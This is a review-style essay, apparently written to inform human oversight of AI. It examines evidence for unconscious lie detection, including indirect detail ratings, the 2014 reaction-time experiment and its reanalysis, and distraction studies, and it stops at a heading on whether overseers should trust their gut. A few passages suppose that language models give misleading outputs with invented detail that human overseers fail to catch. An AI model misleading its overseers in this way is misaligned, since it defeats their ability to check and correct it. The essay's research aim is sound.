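This shows that directing conscious attention can change explicit verdicts, as the focal account requires. It doesn't show that attention explains every indirect advantage, and a shift towards "truth" verdicts isn't in itself a gain in sensitivity. Street and Richardson also say their data can't rule out two other explanations. People who judge lying directly may overlook the useful cues altogether, or they may notice them but be reluctant to call anyone a liar. Neither explanation requires unconscious detection.

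### Judging only the detail

A better test would vary the cue and the observer's awareness separately. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) did this in nine studies, reported in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*. In most of them, observers had to judge how detailed a statement was and ignore everything else. The rationale is that people who remember an event can describe it more fully than people who invent one, and that liars may avoid details that could expose them.

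In the first three studies, observers read students' handwritten accounts of their past 15 minutes on campus. The liars had just acted out stealing an exam. In a pilot with 39 undergraduates, observers who rated how verifiable the account was separated lies from truths much better (d = 0.89) than those who rated truthfulness (d = 0.10). The advantage of verifiability ratings was not significant in the first replication, so the researchers ran a larger one and combined the data from both. Across all 338 observers in the combined data, d was 0.06 for truthfulness, 1.05 for verifiability and 1.11 for detail.

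These effect sizes are scaled by the spread across observers, so they don't measure how accurately single statements can be classified. To classify single statements, Verschuere and colleagues averaged each statement's ratings from roughly 10 to 20 observers. Averaged ratings of detail or verifiability classified 65% to 70% of statements correctly, compared with 50% to 52% for ratings of truthfulness.

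Two of the later studies are harder to reconcile with hidden knowledge. In one, researchers told half of the 150 observers that some statements were lies and that the goal was to detect them. Ratings of detail worked about as well for these observers (d = 0.97) as for those who didn't know (d = 1.02), so the benefit doesn't depend on keeping observers from thinking about lying. In the other, 171 observers watched videos and rated either detail or how much the sender looked away. Both questions were indirect, but ratings of detail distinguished lies from truths much better (d = 1.73) than ratings of gaze did (d = 0.21).

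Verschuere and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people rated statements on 11 cues before giving a verdict. They correctly rated the true statements as more detailed, but they failed to base their verdicts on this difference and did no better than chance.

#### From ratings to verdicts

Sporer and Ulatowska warn that a difference in indirect ratings doesn't mean observers could use them to classify statements. Verschuere and colleagues tested this in their last two studies, in which observers gave verdicts after considering either detail alone or four cues that included detail. *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* (Lob, Chakir and colleagues, 2024) compared free judgment with the detail rule, under which observers rated detail from 0 to 10 and answered "truth" for ratings of 6 or more. In two of the three experiments, some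 observers saw clips with misleading gaze, in which the truth tellers mostly looked away from the interviewer and the liars mostly didn't.

| Experiment | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the detail rule |
|---|---|---|
| Verschuere and colleagues, study 8 (compared with four cues) | 54% | 59% |
| Verschuere and colleagues, study 9 (compared with four cues) | 59% | 66% |
| Lob and colleagues, study 1 (text and video) | 53% | 61% |
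| Lob and colleagues, study 2, ordinary gaze | 57% | 84% |
| Lob and colleagues, study 2, misleading gaze | 57% | 60% |
| Lob and colleagues, study 3, ordinary gaze | about 58% | 79% |
| Lob and colleagues, study 3, misleading gaze | 39% | 68% |

The rule also worked in live interviews. Four interviewers questioned 44 people and applied the same cutoff on the spot, correctly classifying 91% of truths and 67% of lies. That is a d' of about 1.8, compared with the 0.24 that Bond and DePaulo found for direct judgments.

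Having a rule wasn't enough. In their third study, Lob and colleagues gave some observers a similar rule based on gaze. Those observers correctly judged 52% of the ordinary clips and 19% of the misleading ones.

However, the highest figures come from favourable material. Lob and colleagues took all their clips from the live interviews, and the sets in their second and third studies had only eight clips each. The original interviewers had rated the truths in the ordinary set 7.0 for detail on average and the lies 3.0, compared with 6.5 and 4.5 in the misleading set. This smaller difference in detail may explain some of the drop in accuracy that Lob and colleagues attribute to gaze.

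Alibis also suit the rule unusually well. Lob and colleagues cite a meta-analytic effect for detail of 0.94 in alibi studies, compared with about 0.3 across older studies of all kinds. If these are differences in standard deviations, they correspond to about 68% and 56% accuracy. The truth tellers had a recent event to describe and were willing to do so, and the liars were following instructions. Liars who had more at stake or had heard of the rule might add details.

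Even so, the results count against Hartwig and Bond's conclusion that people already use nearly the right cues. Detail was a strong cue in these statements, but people who judged freely made little use of it. Hartwig and Bond's averages may hold for most older experiments but not for situations where one cue is much better than the rest.

### A better question instead of a sensor

If the focal account is right, an indirect question helps because of what it leads the observer to look at. Anyone could then get the same benefit by telling observers openly which feature to rate and how to turn the rating into a verdict, without hiding the purpose of the task or recording a reaction. Street, quoted in the University of Huddersfield's *Indirect Lie Detection is not Evidence of an Unconscious Ability* (2015), said that relying on gut feeling would in that case be "a very bad way to go".

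For AI oversight, this would mean changing what overseers are asked to rate before buying sensors. Detail is probably the wrong thing to ask about, since a language model can add names, dates and places to a false answer as easily as to a true one. A developer would have to compare outputs known to be sound with outputs known to be misleading, find a feature that differs between them, and check that overseers can rate it.

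The focal account concerns ratings that people give deliberately, so it doesn't rule out involuntary reactions to lies. But Street and Vadillo point out that most of the evidence for unconscious lie detection comes from such ratings. Without those ratings, a much smaller set of experiments is left to support it.

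## The 2014 reaction-time experiment and its reanalysis

Reaction times are harder to choose deliberately than ratings. In *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection*, ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney (2014) reported two experiments in which observers judged who was lying no better than chance, but the speed of their key presses depended on who had lied. They reasoned that if primates evolved both to lie and to catch liars, people should be better at catching liars than their verdicts suggest, so perhaps the ability works outside awareness. They predicted that watching someone lie would automatically activate ideas associated with deception, and that watching someone tell the truth would activate ideas associated with truth.

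### The two experiments

The videos showed "suspects" answering questions about a staged theft. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection*, half had taken a $100 bill from a bookshelf and half had not, but all denied it, as instructed. Pacific Standard's *Your Unconscious Mind Is Better Than You Are at Detecting Lies* reports that there were 12 suspects and that each video lasted 90 seconds.

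In the first experiment, 72 observers judged whether suspects were lying and also took a version of the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort pictures and words using the same two keys. Someone who associates a suspect with deception should respond faster when the suspect's photograph shares a key with words like "deceitful" rather than words like "honest". The Association for Psychological Science's *The Unconscious Mind Can Detect a Liar* reported that, on average, the observers associated the liars with deception and the truth tellers with honesty.

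In the second experiment, each of 66 observers watched one suspect who lied and one who told the truth, then sorted words into the categories "truth" and "lie". Before each word, a photograph of one of the two suspects appeared for 17 milliseconds, according to Street and Vadillo. Other images kept observers from noticing the photograph, a technique called masking. Observers responded 4.4 milliseconds faster on congruent trials, in which the word matched the suspect, for example when "deceitful" followed the liar's face. When they saw the photographs normally and said who had lied, they were right 49.6% of the time.

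Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney concluded that people "do have a sense, on some less-conscious level, of when someone is lying". They also suggested that conscious deliberation could spoil accurate unconscious assessments. News coverage turned this into advice to trust one's instincts, and Franz and von Luxburg feared that jurors might follow it.

### Hidden faces and hidden knowledge

Masking stops observers from noticing the photograph, but it doesn't make their opinion of the suspect unconscious. They had already watched both suspects in full view and may have consciously suspected one of lying. That suspicion could make them sort the word "deceitful" more quickly after a masked photograph of that suspect, even if they hadn't unconsciously detected a lie.

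The argument therefore depends on an indirect task advantage. Without one, the reaction times could be a noisy measure of the opinions observers gave in their verdicts. The two main criticisms of the experiment concern whether there was such an advantage.

### Was the control group too weak?

Timothy Levine and Charles Bond replied in 2014 that the verdicts in these experiments were unusually poor. Levine set out the comparison again in 2019, with each effect measured relative to chance:

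| Experiment | Verdicts (d) | Reaction times (d) |
|---|---|---|
| First, with visible photographs | −0.23 | 0.32 |
| Second, with masked photographs | −0.01 | 0.27 |

Reaction times outperform direct verdicts in both rows. But direct verdicts have an average d of about 0.40 in the wider literature, so observers' reactions did no better here than verdicts usually do. In the first experiment, about two-fifths of the gap between the two measures comes from verdicts that were worse than guessing. Levine calls this "exploitation of aberrant controls". The poor verdicts might be due to luck or to unusual suspects. Either way, Levine treats an unusually weak control group as an early warning that a result will not replicate.

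This criticism is more convincing for the first experiment than for the second. Verdicts in the second were right 49.6% of the time, which is only about one standard deviation below average, given how much Bond and DePaulo found accuracy to vary between studies. The benchmark of 0.40 is also imprecise, because it depends on how many statements each observer judged.

Ten Brinke and Carney titled their reply *Wanted: Direct Comparisons of Unconscious and Conscious Lie Detection*. Such a direct comparison is the main strength of the original design. Both measures were based on the same suspects, so if those suspects were hard to read, the reaction times should have been less accurate as well as the verdicts.

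However, the 0.27 for reaction times describes observers' averages, not single key presses. A fair test of whether reaction times were more informative than verdicts had to express both as the share of cases they classify correctly.

### From 4.4 milliseconds to a guess

Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney had made their data public, so Franz and von Luxburg could reanalyze it. They asked how often they could tell from a single reaction time whether a trial was congruent. Because the word is known, this is equivalent to guessing who had lied. If the word is "deceitful" and the response is fast enough to look congruent, the guess is that the face belonged to the liar.

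The expected accuracy follows from the sensitivity, d'. Suppose that congruent and incongruent reaction times form two equally wide bell curves whose peaks are d' standard deviations apart. The best cutoff is halfway between the peaks, at a distance of d'/2 from each. The share of congruent trials on the correct side of the cutoff is then Φ(d'/2), where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The share of incongruent trials on their correct side is the same, so:

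accuracy = Φ(d'/2)

For the masked faces, d' is 0.03, and Φ(0.015) is 50.6%. When d' is small, each additional 0.1 adds only about two percentage points.

The real data led to the same conclusion. Franz and von Luxburg first split each observer's reaction times at the median and classified the faster half as congruent. They proved that this is the best possible rule if reaction times follow either a normal distribution or a lognormal one, which has a long tail of slow responses. The rule was right 50.6% of the time, with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so the plausible range is roughly 50.0% to 51.2%.

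The second method made no assumption about the shape of the distributions. A program found the best cutoff in a random half of each observer's trials and applied it to the other half, repeating this ten times. Its accuracy was 49.3%. When the numbers of congruent and incongruent trials are fixed, a chance pattern in one half tends to be reversed in the other, which pushes accuracy slightly below 50%. The result therefore doesn't mean that observers tended to mistake liars for truth-tellers and vice versa.

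Franz and von Luxburg also checked whether both methods had missed a better cutoff. For each observer, they tried every possible cutoff on all the trials and kept the one that scored best on those same trials. This deliberately overestimates accuracy, because the chosen cutoff partly fits chance patterns in the data. Even so, average accuracy was only 53.7%, slightly below the 54% that ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney had described as incompetence when it was the accuracy of verdicts.

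Almost all of that 3.7-point gain is probably an artifact of picking the best cutoff. Each observer completed about 180 trials of each kind. With that many trials, picking the best of every possible cutoff would produce an average of about 53% even if the reaction times contained no information.

There is also no sign that a minority of observers had unusually informative reaction times. Observers' accuracy with the median rule had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points, and chance alone would produce 2.64 over 360 trials. The best observer scored 56.1%, which is not unusually high for the top of 66 scores that differ only by chance. The experiment therefore gives no support to the idea of recruiting overseers whose reaction times are especially informative.

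The first experiment, in which the photographs were visible, gave a similar accuracy of 51.1%, which suggests that hiding them did not weaken the reactions.

### How a useless guess can come from a significant difference

The difference of 4.4 milliseconds was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but a significant difference in averages can coexist with near-chance accuracy on individual cases. For example, newborn boys are clearly heavier than girls on average, by about 100 grams according to Zerweck, Kao and colleagues (2021) in *Number processing outside awareness?*, yet weight is a poor guide to a baby's sex.

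| | Birth weight | Reaction time, masked faces |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 100 g | 4.4 ms |
| Spread of single cases | about 400 g | 146.5 ms |
| Sensitivity (d') | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Single-case accuracy | 55% | 50.6% |
| Cases in each group | 3,000 | about 11,900 |
| Standard error of the difference | about 10 g | about 2 ms |
| Difference divided by standard error | about 10 | 2.2 |

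Four times as many trials would roughly double the 2.2 in the last row, but accuracy would stay at 50.6%. The original article reported the average single-trial effect of 0.03, but its graph showed the 0.27.

The 0.27 implies a modest ability to identify the liar. Suppose an analyst has all 360 of an observer's responses and knows that exactly one of the two suspects lied. The analyst could guess that the liar is the suspect who made the observer faster at sorting words about lying. If the observers' average differences follow a bell curve, this guess is right with probability Φ(0.27), or about 61%. For comparison, a person whose verdicts had the typical d' of 0.20 would pick the liar from a pair about 56% of the time.

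That looks like an advantage for reaction times, but with 66 observers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 51% to 70%. Franz and von Luxburg also found that the distributions for liars and truth tellers overlapped too heavily for good classification in every way they tried of aggregating trials. An AI developer would also need hundreds of key presses from an overseer to compare two outputs.

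Reaction times could still have been slightly better than verdicts on single cases, since Meyen and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the difference in d' ran from −0.07 to 0.23. Most of the uncertainty concerns the verdicts, because the accuracy of reaction times is known to within about half a percentage point. An advantage near the top of the interval would mean that the verdicts were well below chance, and Levine and Bond's complaint would apply again.

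*Psychological Science*, which had published the experiments, invited ten Brinke and her co-authors to submit a rebuttal. They declined, saying they hoped that "methodological and mathematical experts will take up this conversation", according to the Association for Psychological Science.

### The same inference in other priming studies

Ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney followed a common practice in research on priming, the effect of one stimulus on the response to a later one. Meyen and colleagues call it the "standard reasoning". A researcher finds that people can barely identify a hidden stimulus when asked, but that the stimulus significantly affects their reaction times or brain activity. The researcher infers that reaction times or brain activity are the more sensitive measure, and attributes the extra sensitivity to unconscious processing. The inference about sensitivity fails for the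 reason just given, whether or not the processing is unconscious.

In one of the most influential examples, a 1998 study by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, participants decided whether a visible number was larger or smaller than 5, after another number had appeared for 43 milliseconds between masks. They were about 24 milliseconds faster when both numbers were on the same side of 5. When asked about the hidden stimulus, they did not perform significantly better than chance.

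Only six or seven people took part in each of the direct tasks, with about 100 trials each, while the reaction-time task had 12 people and 512 trials. Meyen and colleagues simulated experiments of this size in which both tasks had the same true sensitivity (a d' of 0.25). The direct result failed to reach significance in 51% of the simulations, while the reaction-time result reached it in 99.5%. The standard reasoning would therefore have led researchers to infer a nonexistent advantage for reaction times about half the time.

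Meyen and colleagues then repeated the reaction-time experiment with 24 people, who completed 256 trials of each task. The hidden numbers again affected reaction times, by 12 milliseconds, but sensitivity was about the same for direct answers (0.26) and reaction times (0.25). When the researchers kept only seven participants and 112 trials each for the direct task, its result was no longer significant, which matches the original experiment.

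#### Reanalysing studies without their data

Most older studies never published their single trials, so Meyen and colleagues worked out how to estimate d' from the published test statistic, t. Leaving out a small correction for the number of participants, their formula is:

d' ≈ t × √((q² + 4/K) / N)

N is the number of participants and K is the number of trials each completed. The term 4/K is the noise that remains after averaging a participant's trials, and q is how much people's true sensitivities differ. The effect looked large because a very small d' can produce a large t when there are many people and many trials. The formula reverses that process.

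For the masked faces, t is 2.22, N is 66 and K is about 360. Meyen and colleagues set q² to 0.0225, the largest value they considered plausible, which makes the reaction times look as sensitive as possible. The formula gives a d' of 0.05, slightly higher than the 0.03 from the full data.

Using this method, they found a significant indirect task advantage in only eight of 44 comparisons from 15 studies. Of the others, 35 showed no significant difference and one showed a significant advantage for direct answers. The eight came from five studies, none of which found an advantage in every condition it tested.

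Some of those eight may be artefacts. Several of the 15 studies excluded participants who did well on the direct task, to keep only people who were unaware of the stimulus. But some people score low by chance, so selecting low scorers makes direct sensitivity look lower than it is. Other studies asked participants to respond to the visible stimulus before the hidden one, which gave them time to forget the hidden one.

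Many of the studies were too small to reliably detect a difference in sensitivity between the two measures, so the 35 nonsignificant comparisons don't show that the measures were equally sensitive. Meyen and colleagues estimate that an experiment the size of the 1998 one would detect a real advantage of 0.25 less than half the time.

#### Making the hidden stimulus easier to see

Zerweck and colleagues ran three larger experiments with the same number task. The first, with 18 participants, had about a 91% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.25. The d' was 0.23 for direct answers and 0.27 for reaction times, and the difference was not significant.

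The other two experiments varied how bright the hidden number was and how long it stayed on screen, to test whether an advantage appears only at certain levels of visibility. At 40 milliseconds, direct answers and reaction times both had a d' of about 0.17. The results still looked like a textbook case of unconscious perception, because the effect on reaction times was clearly significant while direct answers, which were right 53.2% of the time, were not significantly better than chance.

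As the number became easier to see, people's direct answers gained much more accuracy than classifications based on their reaction times. At the highest brightness, people identified 84.5% of the numbers correctly, and classification from their reaction times was 59% accurate. At the longest duration, 80 milliseconds, the figures were 74.6% and 55.1%.

This result doesn't apply directly to lies, because a clearer photograph of a suspect doesn't reveal guilt in the way that a brighter number reveals the correct answer. But it is a reason to doubt that reaction times are generally a more sensitive measure that happened to perform badly in 2014.

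### What remains of unconscious processing

Franz and von Luxburg accept that the 4.4-millisecond difference shows that observers processed some information about which face belonged to the liar. They also do not claim that unconscious processing never happens or that it cannot be demonstrated. They may concede slightly too much about the difference, because a p-value of 0.03 from one experiment is modest evidence, and with only 12 suspects the liars and truth tellers could easily have differed by chance.

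Meyen and colleagues cite older experiments with colours and geometric shapes in which the indirect measure does seem to have been more sensitive. Zerweck and colleagues suggest that simple features such as colour may affect responses quickly, while the meaning of a number needs more elaborate processing. If so, a similar advantage seems unlikely in lie detection, because an observer has to interpret a minute and a half of speech and behaviour.

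Later work has made the same comparison in other areas. *The Conscious Side of ‘Subliminal’ Linguistic Priming*, a meta-analysis of studies with hidden words, applied it to five experiments by Berkovitch and Dehaene in which hidden words changed reaction times by 3 to 16 milliseconds. In the first experiment, d' was 0.087 for reaction times and 0.031 for direct answers, a difference that was not significant. *Neural correlates of unconscious processing in functional magnetic resonance imaging* reports that many brain-imaging studies don't seem to establish an indirect task advantage either.

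There is also evidence that priming can be unconscious. *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach* trained its participants and tested each for five or six hours, with about 500 trials at each interval between the hidden stimulus and the mask. The effect on reaction times followed the same pattern in every participant, although some could identify the hidden stimulus at most intervals and others performed at or near chance. The researchers compared the two measures with the median split, so their case for unconscious priming doesn't depend on the standard reasoning.

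#### Better tests

*How (not) to demonstrate unconscious priming* (2024) recommends larger experiments, direct contrasts between performance and awareness, and Bayesian tests, which can support the absence of an effect as well as its presence. Meyen and colleagues caution that a separate Bayesian test of each task would repeat the original mistake, because the question is whether the two sensitivities differ.

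Another approach is to look at how the measures change instead of which is larger. *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* gives an example in which response times to a masked stimulus stay constant while people's awareness of it varies widely. This pattern suggests that awareness isn't driving the response, and drawing that inference doesn't require both measures to be in the same units.

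A double dissociation is stronger still. The researcher finds two conditions where direct answers are better in the second but the effect on reaction times is smaller. A single source of information would normally move both measures in the same direction. This argument assumes that a measure never gets worse when the information behind it improves, which critics can dispute. In *Better evidence for unconscious priming* (2025), Meyen and Franz suggest replacing that assumption with a second finding, an indirect task advantage in the same experiment.

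Researchers could try this in lie detection by telling some observers to judge only how detailed each suspect's account is, an instruction that has improved verdicts in other experiments. If these observers' verdicts improved while their reaction times depended less on the suspects' faces, a single conscious impression would poorly explain both changes. The experiment would need many more than 12 suspects, and as many verdicts as reaction times.

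## Judging after distraction instead of deliberation

If conscious deliberation spoils accurate unconscious assessments, as ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney suggested, observers should judge more accurately when something stops them from deliberating. Several psychologists have tested this, usually by giving observers a puzzle to solve between watching a statement and judging it. The observers still judge the statement directly, so the method would need neither sensors nor indirect questions.

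### Unconscious thought theory

The idea comes from unconscious thought theory, which the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues developed to explain how people make complicated choices. In their typical experiment, people read 12 facts about each of four options, such as the mileage and legroom of four cars, and then pick the best one. Some pick immediately, some think about it for a few minutes, and some spend those minutes on an unrelated task. In one series of studies, about 60% of the distracted people chose the best option, compared with about 25% of those who deliberated, according to Moi and Shanks (2015), in *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*

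The theory holds that conscious thought can handle only a little information at once, so people who deliberate judge by one or two features and weight them wrongly. Unconscious thought supposedly has far more capacity and, while a person's attention is elsewhere, combines all the features and weights each by its importance.

Lie detection seems well suited to judgment after distraction, because a statement comes with many cues that are each a weak sign of lying. An observer who deliberates might focus on averted gaze, whereas a distracted observer would combine posture, pauses, voice and expression.

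There were reasons to doubt the theory before anyone applied it to lies. One meta-analysis of 92 studies found a small advantage for distraction (0.22 standard deviations). A later one, by Nieuwenstein and colleagues, applied stricter criteria to 61 studies and found that 45 had no significant effect. The average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations after correction for publication bias. The same team's replication with 399 people also found no significant advantage.

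The theory also fits poorly with Hartwig and Bond's estimate that weighting the cues perfectly would barely improve observers' accuracy.

### The original experiments

Reinhard, Greifeneder and Scharmach (2013), in *Unconscious processes improve lie detection*, reported five experiments with large gains from distraction. In the first, 66 people watched eight clips of German men describing a real or invented internship. The clips averaged nearly four minutes. A control group knew beforehand that some of the men might be lying, and gave verdicts straight after the clips. The other two groups thought they were just forming impressions, and learned about the lies only after the last clip. For the next three minutes, one group thought about who had lied, while the other was distracted by searching a grid of letters for non-words. The distracted group was the most accurate.

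The next three experiments varied the materials and found the same pattern, two of them with clips of only 30 seconds. The advantage of distraction over deliberation was 0.56 of the standard deviation across observers in the second experiment and 0.96 in the third. *Do Not Think Carefully?* (Wu, Mei and Yan, 2019) reports that, across all five experiments, the distracted group had an average advantage of about 20 percentage points over both the control group and the deliberating group. The average advantage in sensitivity (d') was about 0.6 across the first four.

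In the fifth experiment, distracted observers' verdicts were related to five cues: shifts of posture, a pleasant expression, fidgeting, a tense voice and silent pauses. According to earlier research, all of these except fidgeting help to distinguish lies from truths. The verdicts of each of the other groups were related to only two cues, neither of them useful for detecting lies.

Even Levine wrote in 2019 that these results "appear to provide compelling evidence" that less conscious detection can do better than direct detection.

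However, overall accuracy in the first experiment was only 54.7%, about the usual figure for direct judgments. If the three groups were the same size and the distracted observers had the average 20-point advantage, they were right about 68% of the time and the other two groups averaged about 48%. So part of the gap may be due to the comparison groups doing worse than usual, as in ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney's experiments.

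### Short clips and divided attention

In 2009, Albrechtsen, Meissner and Susa tried two other ways of limiting deliberation, using videos of true and false confessions. Observers who saw 15 seconds of a confession detected lies better than those who saw three minutes. In a second study, observers of the longer videos did better if they performed a memory task while watching. *Are intuitive responses more accurate at detecting deception than deliberative responses?* (Albrechtsen, 2007) describes the same design, in which the short videos consisted of three five-second clips and the second study also included a group who had to give reasons for their verdicts.

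Street and Vadillo explain the short-clip results through conscious reasoning. In their account, a few seconds of video contain little of the story, so observers rely on the speaker's behaviour, which helps only if that behaviour is informative. In 2015, Street and Masip found that short clips reduced accuracy. *The impact of thin(ner) slicing on deception detection*, a thesis with 262 participants and 12 speakers, compared full-length clips with six shorter lengths between 5 and 30 seconds and found no significant difference in people's ability to tell lies from truths.

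The evidence on divided attention is also unsettled. Street and Vadillo cite a 2000 study by Feeley and Young as showing that a second task lowers accuracy, but Wu and colleagues cite the same study as showing that it raises accuracy.

### Four attempts to replicate the advantage

Moi and Shanks repeated Reinhard and colleagues' first experiment with one change. They treated all participants identically until the clips had ended. One group then judged immediately, one after three minutes of deliberation, and one after being distracted by a word search for three minutes. In the original experiment, only the control group knew about the lies while watching, which could have affected its verdicts. Without a sound control group, an advantage of distraction over deliberation is ambiguous, because deliberating might have made people worse at detecting lies.

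In their first experiment, 116 online participants watched eight people describe a real or invented holiday. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, and overall it was 46.6%, significantly worse than guessing. The speakers may have been unusually convincing liars because they had recorded their true story first and could model the false one on it.

For the second experiment, with 110 participants, Moi and Shanks filmed new speakers acting out four of the cues that distracted observers had apparently used in 2013. The speakers shifted posture and paused more when lying, and fidgeted more and looked more pleasant when telling the truth. Accuracy rose to 55.8%, so observers picked up on some of these cues, but distraction still gave no significant advantage.

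In a laboratory in China, Wu and colleagues used ten clips of people describing real or invented trips. Their first study compared distraction with immediate judgment in 145 students, who either watched the videos or heard an electronic voice read the transcripts. For the second study, they replaced the four clips that people had judged worst, then compared distraction with deliberation in 140 students, who either watched the videos or read the transcripts. They suspected that deliberating observers in earlier experiments had done worse because they had to rely on memory, so they showed their own deliberating observers every statement twice.

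The table gives the average sensitivity of each group. A negative value means that observers tended to mistake lies for truths and truths for lies.

| Experiment | Distracted (d') | Deliberating (d') | Immediate (d') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moi and Shanks, experiment 1 | −0.13 | −0.26 | −0.10 |
| Moi and Shanks, experiment 2 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Wu and colleagues, study 1, video | −0.12 | – | −0.08 |
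| Wu and colleagues, study 1, audio | −0.09 | – | −0.14 |
| Wu and colleagues, study 2, video | 0.69 | 0.61 | – |
| Wu and colleagues, study 2, text | 0.37 | 0.64 | – |

Both teams also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if distraction has no advantage and if it has one. Moi and Shanks found the data about five times more probable with no advantage, in both experiments and against both comparison groups. Wu and colleagues based the size of the hypothesized advantage on the original effect. Their data were about 8 times more probable with no advantage in the first study and 16 times in the second when performance was measured by percent correct, but only about 2 and 3.5 times when it was measured by sensitivity. The sensitivity ratios seem too low, because they were calculated with standard errors more than twice as large as the published group results imply.

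These Bayes factors are mostly evidence against a large advantage. Moi and Shanks could have missed a small one, because they chose group sizes to detect a difference of 0.70 standard deviations and had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference half that size. Pooling the experiments, with more weight on the more precise results, gives a narrower range. Distracted observers' d' was 0.01 lower than that of deliberating observers and the same as that of observers who judged immediately, with a margin of error of about 0.18 each way. An advantage of perhaps four percentage points is compatible with these results, but an advantage of 20 is not.

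### Why the results conflict

Levine counted five findings for an advantage of judging after distraction and four against it, and asked which set to believe. The negative findings deserve more weight, because one team produced all five positive results, while two independent teams, with 511 participants between them, produced the four negative ones.

Differences in procedure could still matter. Moi and Shanks used shorter clips than the first original experiment, but Reinhard and colleagues had found an advantage for distraction with even shorter ones. Moi and Shanks ran their study online, but Wu and colleagues did not. Wu and colleagues used Sudoku as the distraction instead of a word search. They also told observers about the lies before showing the clips, though experiments on other decisions have found an advantage for distraction even when people knew the task from the start.

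Wu and colleagues' comparisons were not perfectly matched either. In their first study, the immediate group judged each clip as it ended, while the distracted group had to remember all ten. In the second, only the deliberating group saw the statements twice. Better memory in these comparison groups could have hidden a real benefit of distraction in both studies. It can't explain Moi and Shanks's results, because their immediate group also waited until the last clip had ended.

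Another possibility is that the clips suited one way of thinking better than the other. With only eight or ten clips, most of the senders could have been matched, meaning they look as honest as they are, and Levine expects intuition to do best with such senders. This would explain why studies disagree, but it doesn't fit the replications well. Observers in Wu and colleagues' second study were right 62% of the time, so those senders were fairly easy to read, yet distraction gave no advantage even with video.

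Chance and selective reporting are harder to assess. With about 22 people in each group, the first original experiment had only a 60–65% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.70. If the other four were as small, all five would have detected it only about one time in ten, even if the effect were real. That is a mild reason to suspect, but not direct evidence, that some unsuccessful analyses or experiments went unreported. The wider literature on unconscious thought is more concerning, because Nieuwenstein and colleagues found that its significant results typically came from small samples.

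Street and Vadillo argue that, across research on unconscious influences, findings either fail to replicate or have an ordinary conscious explanation. In a famous 1996 experiment, for example, people walked more slowly after reading words associated with old age, but a later team couldn't reproduce the effect and suggested that the experimenters' expectations had caused it. Street and Vadillo credit unconscious thought theory with making predictions clear enough to be proved wrong. But even if observers reliably judged better after distraction than after deliberation, that wouldn't prove that unconscious thought had occurred, because they might form an opinion while watching and then talk themselves out of it when given three minutes to think.

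### Distrust and false beliefs about cues

In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) reasoned that distrust makes people think more carefully, and that careful thinkers rely on false beliefs about how liars behave. To induce distrust without mentioning it, they had some observers squint while watching the videos, while others opened their eyes wide to induce trust. In a pilot with 24 people, squinting lowered trust in photographed faces from 4.64 to 3.90 on a 7-point scale.

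In the main experiment, 93 students watched eight of the theft videos made by ten Brinke, Stimson and Carney and rated how deceptive each suspect was on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Observers | Rating of liars | Rating of truth tellers |
|---|---|---|
| Squinting (distrust) | 3.27 | 4.15 |
| Eyes wide (trust) | 4.22 | 3.27 |

Squinting observers judged the truth tellers more deceptive than the liars, while wide-eyed observers correctly judged the liars more deceptive. But squinting didn't make people more suspicious overall, which is odd if it induced distrust. Stel and colleagues also hadn't predicted that trusting observers would succeed. In their second experiment, squinting observers again judged the truth tellers more deceptive, but wide-eyed observers and those with no instructions couldn't distinguish them from the liars. That experiment had 54 students, who each watched one of four silent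 videos, so only about nine people contributed to each average.

In the second experiment, observers also explained their verdicts. Squinting observers mentioned more false signs of lying, such as averted gaze, when the sender was truthful. Controlling for these false signs reduced the statistical effect of distrust by about a fifth, from 0.59 to 0.48. But observers gave their reasons after their ratings, so someone who had already decided that a truth teller was lying may have looked for signs to justify that decision.

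Levine objected that uninformative cues can't push observers far below chance. Stel and van Dijk (2021) answered in *Response* that one of the false beliefs is worse than uninformative, because people think liars move their hands more, when on average they move them less. They also argued that the studies of suspicion Levine had cited don't apply, because a suspicious person is unsure of someone's motives, whereas a distrustful person expects them to be bad.

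The mechanism proposed in the reply could explain the direction of the effect, but it is too weak to explain the size. Only 28% of the observers mentioned hand movements, while the reversal in the second experiment was about two standard deviations. Stel and van Dijk say that the false cues explain only part of the effect. With four videos and 54 observers, unusual senders remain a more likely explanation than careful thought generally harming judgment.

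### Truth-default theory

Levine's own theory predicts that unreflective observers will be worse at catching lies. According to truth-default theory, people passively believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. As Levine puts it, "The human unconscious is a believer, not a skeptic." Believing by default saves effort and makes cooperation possible, and it usually works because most communication is honest. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert had earlier proposed a similar model, in which disbelief takes extra mental work.

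In Levine's favourite example, a research assistant poses as another participant in a psychology experiment. Real participants almost never suspect this, so their accuracy at detecting the lie is close to zero. That is far below the 54% found in experiments that ask people to look for lies, and make them suspicious by asking.

If the theory is right, an overseer who accepts a misleading output without questioning it has no hidden suspicion for a sensor to record. But the theory is about what people believe, so it doesn't rule out a bodily reaction that never affects belief. The truth bias may also have other explanations. Stel and van Dijk cite Street's proposal that people who lack good cues guess "true" because most statements are true.

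In Moi and Shanks's first experiment, observers who judged immediately leaned most towards "true", those who had deliberated hardly leaned either way, and the distracted group fell in between, as one would expect if doubt takes effort. But the difference disappeared in the second experiment, and deliberation didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell lies from truths in either experiment. Thinking longer may make people readier to say "lie" without making them better at identifying lies. Levine reports a similar result for suspicion, which makes people better at spotting lies but worse at recognising truths, with little net effect.

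### Should overseers trust their gut?

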